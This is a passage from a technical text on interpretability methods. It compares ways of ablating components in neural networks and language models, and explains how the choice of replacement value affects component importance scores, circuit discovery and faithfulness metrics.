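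## What value to give a removed hidden unit

Researchers can also erase a hidden unit or a larger component inside the network, which is called ablation. They give the network an ordinary, complete input, overwrite the value of one component, and let the later layers compute the output from the altered state. Although the input is ordinary, the altered state may be unlike those the network normally produces. Like a missing word, the missing value needs a replacement. DiffMask learned a vector for this purpose. Most studies of language models use simpler replacements, and the choice affects which components appear to matter.

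### Heads, blocks and the residual stream

In a transformer, each token has a vector that the layers keep adding to, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks make the additions. An attention head moves information between tokens: it assigns a weight to each token it can read and adds up transformed versions of their vectors in those proportions. An MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one token at a time and passes its vector through a layer of hidden units. If $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, then

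$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \sum_k h_{i,k} + m_i,$$

where $h_{i,k}$ is the output of head $k$ and $m_i$ is the output of the MLP block.

Leaving a head's output out of the sum it belongs to is the same as replacing it with a zero vector. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by multiplying each head's output by a gate and setting the gate to 0. This changes both the head's direct contribution to the model's output and the input to every later layer. Those layers were trained on sums that included the head's real output, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

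### Six replacements

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $A(x)$ for a component's value on input $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ for the model's output when a researcher sets that value to $a$. They measure the component's importance by the average loss

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\; L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of inputs for one task and $L$ compares the new output with the original one, usually by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the ablation changes nothing, the loss is zero.

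| Method | What replaces $A(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, the average over the task's inputs |
| Resample | $A(X')$, the value on another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, the value on an edited copy of the same input |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\, L(M_A(X, a), M(X))$, the constant with the lowest loss |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a normal distribution |

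In counterfactual ablation, a researcher edits the input to remove only the information that the task depends on. If the model has to complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, changing 1812 to 1801 makes nearly every completion valid. The researcher has to devise an edit for each task, and some tasks have no good one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for what Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation.

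Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the edited copy still resembles the input. Adding Gaussian noise is also partial because the result still depends on the original value. If a unit is either +1 or −1 and the noise has three times the unit's standard deviation, the sign of the result still matches the original 63 per cent of the time. Li and Janson point out that a learned mask can also leak information about the values it removes if the network that selects the mask takes those values as input, as DiffMask's predictor does.

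Replacing a hidden unit's value with its mean can still preserve information about the input. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, but only the longest prompts reach the last positions. If only one prompt reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own value. They avoid this by taking a single mean over all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Deletion and spoofing

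Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. The replacement value may make later layers treat the input as a different one. It may also conflict with the information in other components and produce states that never occurred in training, to which later layers may respond unpredictably.

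Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, assigns each a different label with certainty, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the sensible output is 0.5 for each label, and the divergence from the original output is log 2, or about 0.69. (The paper prints log 0.5, which has the wrong sign.) If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. The component carries the same information in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the replacement value.

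Li and Janson want an importance score to measure deletion alone. Every total ablation deletes all the information the component could have conveyed about the particular input, so any difference in loss between two total ablations must come from spoofing.

### Two cases worked through

A single unit is enough to compare the methods. Suppose it equals +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the loss is the squared difference from the original output. In the first of two cases, the later layers use only the unit's square, and in the second, they output the unit's value.

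| Replacement | Later layers use the square | Later layers use the value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Mean (which is 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the original output is always 1, so the later layers do not need the unit's sign, and deleting that information does no harm. Zero and mean ablation still raise the loss by 1, because they set the unit to 0, a value it never takes. Resampling sets the unit to +1 or −1, and the optimal constant is either of these values, so both methods leave the output unchanged.

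When the later layers use the value itself, its sign matters, and no constant can supply it. Replacing the value with a constant $a$ gives an average loss of $1 + a^2$, which is lowest at $a = 0$. Resampling draws the right sign half the time, with a loss of 0, and the wrong sign half the time, with a loss of $2^2 = 4$, so its average loss is 2. The extra loss of 1 over the best constant is spoofing, even though resampling uses only values that the unit often has.

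No fixed method always gives the lowest loss. Resampling is best in one case and worst in the other. With counterfactual ablation, the loss in both cases depends on the edit. If the edited input always reverses the unit's sign, the loss is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. If it always preserves the sign, the loss is 0 in both.

The second case is an example of a general rule. Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant when the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error. If the output is the unit's value, the average loss is the variance of that value under mean ablation, twice the variance under resampling, and the variance plus the square of the mean under zero ablation. For a unit that is equally often 9 or 11, these losses are 1, 2 and 101. Transformers are far from linear, so the rule does not justify using the mean in general.

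### Why the best constant has the lowest loss

The proof that no total ablation can do less damage than the optimal constant takes only a few lines. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component always has the value $a$:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Now let the replacement be a random value $R$, independent of the input. Knowing that $R$ equals some particular $a$ reveals nothing about $X$, so the average loss in those cases is just $g(a)$. Averaging over all the values that $R$ can take gives

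$$\mathbb{E}_{R, X}\, L\big(M_A(X, R),\, M(X)\big) = \mathbb{E}_R\,[g(R)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*).$$

An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it. This argument covers zero and mean ablation because each uses a constant, and it covers resampling because the replacement value comes from another input. It fails for partial ablations, where the replacement value $R$ depends on the input $X$, and these can reduce performance less. For example, adding a little noise barely affects performance.

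The theorem guarantees that a best constant is at least as good as the others, but not that a search will find it. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which can settle on a constant that isn't the best. The measured optimal loss may therefore be somewhat too high.

### Measurements in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a standard test for studies of this kind. The model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". They ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time. They made the counterfactual prompts by replacing the names with different, randomly chosen ones.

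| Method | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using a better constant removes about nine-tenths of the loss from zero ablation and two-thirds of the loss from mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess to spoofing, which follows from their definitions. The optimal method's average loss is only 12 per cent of the counterfactual method's, although the two are close for the median component, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

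The rank correlations compare how the methods rank the 156 components. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best earlier measure of deletion, so they take its high correlation with their method, 0.907, as support for their method. Some of this agreement could arise because both methods preserve whatever all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next. But mean ablation also preserves this information and reaches only 0.825, so this can't be the whole explanation.

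### Is the mean gentler than zero?

The mean is usually considered a safer replacement value than zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes mean ablation as reducing the risk of activations that never occur in normal operation. The GPT-2 results support this view on average. The mean can be safer for the unit that is always 9 or 11, because later layers adapted to values near 10 will respond badly to 0.

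In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and removed more and more feature maps, which are groups of units that look for the same pattern at every position in an image. Fixing the feature maps at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their mean, even though they computed a separate mean for each position. They used zero for the rest of their experiments.

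They do not explain the difference, but it is probably because their networks used ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero. Zero is then a common value that means "pattern absent", while the mean may be a value the unit rarely takes. Suppose a unit is 0 on 90 per cent of images and 10 on the rest, and the next layer outputs 1 if the unit is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Zero ablation gives the wrong output on 10 per cent of images. The mean is 1, so mean ablation makes the output 1 on every image, which is wrong for 90 per cent of them.

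The choice between zeros and means sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with means (standard deviations of about 6 or 7). Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent, so both replacements show that the selected heads matter more for GSM8K than random ones.

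Zero and mean ablation also measure different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into an average over prompts and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Mean ablation of a head that adds the same vector to every prompt therefore has no effect, even if later layers depend on that vector. In preliminary tests, the mean ablations that the researchers were able to run often hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. They used zero ablation instead, and they interpret a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads' total output, including the average.

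Training a network with dropout would teach its later layers to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation would then measure deletion accurately, but they advise against such training for two reasons. Retraining changes the model the researcher wanted to explain, and dropout encourages a network to spread the same function across many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does.

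### The most common value, or a weaker signal

Peak ablation replaces a unit's value with the value it takes most often. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed it in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They hypothesized that a unit has a default value when its input contains nothing relevant, and that moving it away from that default adds noise. To find the peak, they sort a unit's values into narrow bins and use the middle of the fullest bin. Most of the attention-head units they studied have a single peak near zero, but a minority have a peak elsewhere or have two peaks.

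Pochinkov and colleagues removed a random 50 or 90 per cent of these units from four models. In Mistral 7B, with half the units removed, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.05 per cent to 51.30 when the removed units were set to the peak, 49.71 when set to the mean and 48.03 when set to zero. In a vision transformer, the results of the three methods were too close to separate. In RoBERTa, the peak was best with half the units removed (52.55 per cent, against 48.69 for zero) but worst of the three with 90 per cent removed (6.37, against 11.20 for zero). Resampling was usually much worse, at 17.93 to 27.01 per cent in Mistral with half the units removed. But they took the resampled values from random characters, random tokens or generated text, not from other examples in the dataset, so some of these values may themselves have been unusual.

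Replacing a removed unit with a peak of its distribution has limits, as the two worked cases show. A unit that is equally often +1 and −1 has two peaks. Choosing either gives a loss of 0 when the later layers use the unit's square, but a loss of 2 when they use its value, because the replacement has the wrong sign half the time. In a component with many units, combining the peaks of the separate units can also produce a vector that never occurs.

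A researcher can also turn a component down without removing it. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) names rescaling as one of two replacements that would give more faithful estimates than the zero ablation it used, the other being the mean. Li and Janson's search for important connections uses a general form of this, the mixture

$$\alpha A(x) + (1 - \alpha)\,a,$$

which scales the component down when $a = 0$. With α at 0.5, the unit in the worked cases becomes +0.5 or −0.5. The loss is 0.56 if the later layers use the square and 0.25 if they use the value. The second number is small because the sign is still there, and a later layer could scale the value back up, as with a partial mask. Scaling therefore measures how sensitive the output is to the component's strength, and a low loss does not show that the model could do without it.

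### States the model never reaches by itself

A replacement value can be normal for its unit but abnormal in combination with the values of other units. Li and Janson argue that nearly every internal ablation creates such a combination. The other neurons in a layer usually determine each neuron's value almost exactly, so changing one neuron gives a combination that the model would almost never produce. They conclude that researchers should ask whether the later layers respond to the difference, and that asking whether an ablated state is out-of-distribution (OOD) is of little use.

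In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in patching, where a researcher copies part of one input's hidden state into another's. Resample ablation is a kind of patching. If all the natural states of two units lie within a circle of radius $r$, taking the first unit's value from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second's from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$. This point is $1.41r$ from the centre, so the pair is unnatural even though each value occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every shape except a box aligned with the units. They also measured three common interventions on language models, and all three moved the hidden states away from their natural distribution.

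Divergence from natural activations does not affect the output if the weights in later layers cancel it out. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

Their example is a small circuit with four inputs and three ReLU units, which predicts class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. The two natural states for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. The two for class B score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class-B state $(0,0,1,0)$ raises its score to 0.5 and changes the prediction to A. But the whole score comes from the third unit, which outputs zero on all four natural states. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a mechanism for recognising class A that the circuit doesn't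 use on any natural state.

Grant and colleagues then move the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural class-A states. The prediction returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the hidden pathway was responsible. This check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest point, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, is the exact average of the two class-A states, and the circuit gives that average a score of 0 as well. Any class-A input would lose its label if its state were replaced with the class average, so the example also shows a risk of mean ablation.

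Researchers cannot easily measure how often real experiments depend on hidden pathways, because nobody knows the correct answer for a real network. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. Among interventions that gave the expected answer, they tested whether distance from the natural states could identify those that had used a planted pathway. On a task that involved continuing "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance in every model, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where guessing gives 0.5. Interventions that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to the natural states than those that did not.

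Liu and Chen's results suggest that we cannot rule out a hidden pathway just because an intervention leaves the hidden states close to the originals, though papers often offer this closeness as reassurance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that its interventions on the Gemma 3 model left the hidden states almost parallel to the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99) and changed their length by at most 10 per cent, similar to the natural variation between inputs. The study has better evidence against a general disruption. Its interventions moved the states about equally far at every token position tested, but only those at one position changed the output, whereas a general disruption would probably have had effects at the others too.

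To test an intervention, Liu and Chen rerun the model with every later MLP unit that they monitor held within the range it has on natural inputs with the same output, and measure how much of the decision disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended heavily on units outside their range. This is encouraging, but in the models with planted pathways, the test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the cases in which units left their range and at most 2.6 per cent of those in which every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Liu and Chen tested methods that patch or shift a hidden state, not zero ablation, which could well push later units further outside their range.

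### What the best constant cannot show

Optimal ablation measures the best the model could have done on the task without the component, as Li and Janson state. The main objection is that researchers usually want to know what the component did, and replacing it with the constant that gives the best performance may not show that.

In the worked case where the later layers use the square of the unit's value, the optimal loss is 0. This correctly shows that those layers don't need the unit's sign. They do need a value whose square is 1, which the unit supplied on every input, but the optimal constant also supplies one, so the score leaves out this contribution. The same could happen in GPT-2. A head that signals on every prompt that a name should come next may be essential, but a constant trained on those prompts can send the same signal.

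The optimal constant may also start a computation that the model does not normally carry out. Suppose a second unit, B, always has the same value as A, and the later layers output A's value unless it is above 2, in which case they output B's. On real inputs A is never above 2, so the output always comes from A. Zero and mean ablation of A produce an error of 1, and resampling produces an error of 2. Any constant above 2, such as 3, is optimal and produces no error, because it makes the later layers output B's value instead. The model could have managed without A, but it would be wrong to conclude that A did nothing. De Cao and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for the same mistake with inputs, where someone concludes that a model ignored part of an input because that part can be removed.

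Liu and Chen provide some evidence that optimisation finds such detours. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the hidden state so that swapping the state's value along that direction between two inputs changes the answer. On the pronoun task, in models with planted pathways that drove units out of their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural states in the later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 per cent. Liu and Chen did not test an optimal constant, which has less freedom because it must be the same for every input. But gradient descent chooses the constant too, and its definition does not require it to be close to values that the component actually takes.

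Li and Janson can reply that the other replacements do not show what the component did either, because their losses mix its contribution with the effects of spoofing. This is a good reason to treat a large loss from zero ablation with caution, but a small optimal loss is still not evidence that the component was unused. If even the best constant causes a large loss, and the optimisation has worked, the model needs information about the particular input that only this component provides. A loss near zero shows only that the model could produce nearly the same outputs without that information, and it may still have used the component on every prompt. Resampling helps to show whether it did. In the example with the backup unit, resampling raises the loss by 2 while the optimal constant does not raise it at all, which is a sign that the later layers normally use A.

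## Removing many units at once

Ablating one component shows how a model performs without it, but a task such as completing a sentence with the right name may involve dozens of components. To find them, researchers ablate everything else and check that the model can still do the task. They call the remaining components and connections a circuit.

Circuit discovery is subset erasure inside the network. Let $G$ be the set of all connections between components, and let $M_C(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$ after a researcher has ablated every connection outside $C$. The aim is to find

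$$\min_{C \subseteq G} |C| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_X\, D\big(M(X) \,\|\, M_C(X)\big) \le m,$$

which is the earlier objective for words, averaged over the prompts of a task.

Because transformer components add their outputs to the residual stream, each one can pass information directly to any later one. GPT-2 small has 11,611 such connections among its 156 components, the input and the output, counting one input per attention head. Ablating a connection changes what one component receives from another but leaves the sender's other connections intact. There are too many connections for an exact search.

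### Three ways to search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a greedy method. It works back from the output towards the input, ablating one connection at a time, and restores a connection only if removing it changes the output by more than a threshold. This requires running the model once for every connection. The threshold applies to each step separately, so a thousand deletions that each increase the divergence by 0.005 can increase it by 5 in total. The result also depends on the order in which connections are tested, as it does in input reduction. If two connections are redundant, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other.

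Attribution patching uses gradients instead of separate runs. It needs a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, edited so that the correct answer changes. If $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$ and $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, the estimated effect of replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one is

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}.$$

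Scoring every component takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass. The score is the first-order Taylor estimate described earlier, and saturation affects it in the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses two improved versions. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points on the path between the two prompts' embeddings. RelP keeps a single backward pass but treats some quantities, such as attention weights, as constants when computing the gradient.

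Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to fit a mask with one value for each component, as earlier methods did for words and pixels. Unlike attribution patching, it evaluates combinations of removals. It will still discard one of two redundant components, as an exact search would.

### What the sum of single effects leaves out

Attribution patching scores each component separately, and the highest-scoring ones form the circuit. A second-order expansion shows what this ignores. If ablation changes the activations of components $i$ and $j$ by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the change in the output measure is approximately

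$$g_i^{\top}\delta_i + g_j^{\top}\delta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_j^{\top}H_{jj}\delta_j + \delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

where $g$ stands for the gradients and $H$ for the second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the two gradient terms. Ablating each component separately also captures the terms in $H_{ii}$ and $H_{jj}$, but neither method captures the last term, the interaction. GPT-2 small's 156 components have 12,090 pairs, each with its own interaction, and larger groups add more.

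Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured one such pair in a small language model. Given a prompt with an open angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece of the network lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate drops in probability add up to 0.693, which exceeds the original probability, while the joint drop is 0.501. In log-probability, the separate losses of 1.24 and 0.81 add up to 2.05, while the joint loss is 2.48. The joint loss is therefore smaller than the sum in probability but larger in log-probability, so a claim that two components are redundant is incomplete without the scale.

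Interactions also arise when later components compensate for a removed one, which researchers call self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer of a language model could lead another to compensate, and named this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single attention heads from several families of models. The repair was incomplete and varied between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

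Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Suppose the stream contains 6 in the direction of the answer and 8 in a perpendicular direction. Its length is 10, so the component in the answer direction becomes 6/10 = 0.6. Removing a head that supplied 2 of the 6 shortens the stream to 8.94, so that component becomes 4/8.94 = 0.45. If the length had stayed at 10, it would have been 0.4, so rescaling makes up about a quarter of the loss. RelP holds the scaling factor constant in its backward pass, so it would credit this head with the full 0.2.

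Other repairs involve components that do little unless something is missing. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and a later backup head adds 3 only when the first head's contribution is absent. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 1, even though it contributes 4 in the intact model. A search may therefore discard the first head and keep the backup. ACDC has an advantage here because it starts at the output, so it tests the backup while the first head is still in place. Removing the backup then has no effect, so ACDC deletes it, and the first head becomes necessary.

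### Errors in opposite directions

A harsh replacement value makes a circuit too large, because damage from the replacement makes unneeded components look necessary. A search for sufficiency makes it too small by dropping components that the model used but could do without. Both errors can occur in the same circuit, as in this invented network with four units:

$$y = \operatorname{clip}(A + B) + (C - 10) + (D^2 - 1).$$

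The clip function limits its input to the range from −1 to 1. $A$ and $B$ are always equal, and are +1 or −1 depending on the prompt. $C$ is always 10. $D$ is also +1 or −1, but varies independently of $A$. The output therefore always equals $A$, and depends on the prompt only through the sign that $A$ and $B$ share. The table shows the smallest circuit that preserves the output exactly under each replacement.

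| Replacement | Smallest circuit |
|---|---|
| Zero | $A$ or $B$, with $C$ and $D$ |
| Mean | $A$ or $B$, with $D$ |
| Resample | $A$ and $B$ |
| Optimal constant | $A$ or $B$ |

Zero ablation keeps $C$ because later layers depend on its value being near 10, and $D$ because they depend on its square being 1. It also drops one of the two units that carry the answer. Mean ablation and resampling each give a circuit of two units, but only resampling gives the correct two, so a circuit of the right size can still contain wrong units.

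Resampling succeeds here because it sometimes gives $B$ the opposite sign to $A$, which makes the output 0. This spoofing happens to reveal that the output depends on both units. In another network, inconsistent values like these could activate a hidden pathway, and the search would keep units that the model does not normally use.

Optimal ablation removes $C$ and $D$ from the circuit but keeps only one of $A$ and $B$. Li and Janson also use optimal ablation to discover circuits, and their theorem about single components extends to any set of ablated components. For a given circuit, the best constants do no more damage than zeros, means or values resampled independently of the prompt. So any circuit that meets the tolerance with one of these replacements also meets it with the best constants, and the smallest circuit under optimal ablation is never larger than the smallest under the others.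 Because this follows from the definition, a smaller circuit does not show whether the method has removed spoofing or discarded components that the model used, and in the invented network the method does both.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studies small transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. One of them outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every prompt. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy.

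Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, subnetwork probing and a gradient method on this network and one other. Their reference circuits contained the connections needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered the reference circuits. Miller and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing and the gradient method to score connections, and changed the reference circuits to contain the connections needed under resampling. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly.

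Whether the extra connection is an error depends on what researchers want to explain. The program needs the positions, so an explanation of the whole program should include them, but an explanation of how the output depends on the particular characters can leave them out, like any other constant component. Researchers therefore have to decide which explanation they want before they choose a replacement.

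### How much the score depends on the test

The best-known circuit in a trained language model is Wang and colleagues' 2023 circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the name-completion task from the previous section. They tested it by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct name survived:

$$100 \times \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}},$$

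where $F$ and $M$ are the logits of the ablated and the full model. A score of 100 per cent means that the circuit prefers the correct name as strongly as the full model does. The circuit scored 87 per cent.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, replacing them with means, and left each head in the circuit active only at particular positions in the sentence. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score, and when the circuit was still restricted to those positions, the median was well over 100 per cent. The score fell when they used resampled values instead of means, ablated at every position, or computed the means from fewer prompts. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

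The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 100 per cent. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75 and 300, gives 187.5. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gave the lower score on their data too. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and some reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model's preference, which is the denominator, was close to zero on those prompts.

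Some scores are still meaningful. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating connections when a circuit is defined by its connections, and testing at particular positions when it is defined at those positions. Other choices depend on the question. For example, zero ablation tests whether a circuit includes the parts that recognise that a name should come next, while this recognition is assumed with mean ablation. Scores for two circuits are comparable only if they come from the same test, and the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed all used different tests.

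### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can score well on one set of prompts and still explain little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether the same components matter on every prompt of a task, and whether they matter more for that task than for others. The study covers five models of up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the top 10 per cent of units by attribution score. The task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of the prompts.

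They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. In the table, consistency is the median share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how many more percentage points accuracy falls after ablating the task's own circuit than after ablating another task's.

| Units and scoring method | Consistency | Specificity |
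|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and blocks are consistent largely because they contain the same general-purpose parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Addition was an exception, since ablating only the components that its circuit did not share with another task's circuit removed 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on that task, compared with 25 per cent for the other tasks.

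Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Accuracy on each task falls most when its own circuit is ablated, except for indirect objects, where the ablation did not change accuracy. But few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. The model may use different neurons each time, or errors in the attribution scores may make the rankings unstable. The scoring method has a large effect. For heads and blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

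Zero ablation could have exaggerated the importance of the shared MLP blocks, so the researchers repeated the ablations with means instead of zeros. For heads and blocks, the drops in accuracy from the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97 under either scoring method. For neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80. The circuits of heads and blocks were still unspecific. This is good evidence that zero ablation did not cause the finding. The result does not contradict Miller and colleagues, because the rerun tested the same circuits, and a circuit made from the top 10 per cent of units cannot grow when the replacement is harsher.

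### Pruning against the worst case

To address over-aggressive pruning, Bushnaq and colleagues require a circuit to preserve the output under any combination of full or partial removals among the parts outside it. An ordinary search tests only the case where all of those parts are removed.

They apply this to pieces of the network's weights. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$. Each subcomponent reads one direction in its input, $V_c$, and writes one direction in its output, $U_c$. A second network gives every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. The mask on a subcomponent is

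$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while one with an importance of 0 can have any mask value from 0 to 1. Training draws some values of $r_c$ at random. An adversarial optimiser picks others to make the output as wrong as possible, and training adjusts the importances and the subcomponents to reduce the resulting error.

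This identifies parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of "his" and another subtracts 3. An ordinary mask can drop both without changing the output. The adversarial optimiser can remove only one, which changes the score by 3, so both have to stay if the whole output must be preserved. The requirement also allows researchers to combine circuits from different prompts, because adding parts that another prompt needs should not break the first prediction. Adding parts to an ordinary sufficient subset can break the prediction, as the counting example showed.

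Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into subcomponents. About 10,000 were in use, with an average of 205 at each position. They then held the subcomponents fixed and searched for the circuit, meaning the subcomponents needed to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The table gives the probability of "her" under three ways of setting the subcomponents outside the circuit. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

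| Method of pruning | Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Others set at random | Others set adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents suggest a simple mechanism. Four carry the femaleness of "princess" to the next word, and two detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. Bushnaq and colleagues found that almost the same pathways were the strongest in the larger circuit. But the six fail completely when the optimiser restores some of the removed subcomponents. Pruning with random settings alone gave 14 subcomponents, which failed just as badly.

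The bracket prompt allows a more direct check. The full model depended on the circuit's second-layer attention outputs, since removing them lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When all the subcomponents outside the circuit were also removed, the same ablation left the probability at about 1. When those subcomponents were instead set adversarially, the ablation lowered it to 0.021. The ordinary test, which removes everything outside the circuit, would have suggested that these outputs could be removed too, resulting in over-aggressive pruning.

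The contrast between 6 and 150 units probably overstates the effect of the adversarial requirement. The search with ordinary masks used a size penalty of 1.0, while the adversarial search used 0.09, with the same total weight on accuracy. With a lower penalty, the ordinary search might have kept more than six units. The six it did keep still fail under adversarial settings, but a comparison at equal penalties would show how much of the difference in size comes from the requirement.

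Adversarial settings can also be too harsh. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each randomly add 0.01 to a score or subtract 0.01 from it. Their total is usually about 0.3 in either direction, but an optimiser that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. To limit this problem, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimiser use the same settings for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate the decomposition. Pruning for a single prompt lacks this constraint, so some of the 150 subcomponents may be in the circuit only to withstand combinations of removals that have little to do with the model's normal computation. Harsh replacements cause the same kind of error.

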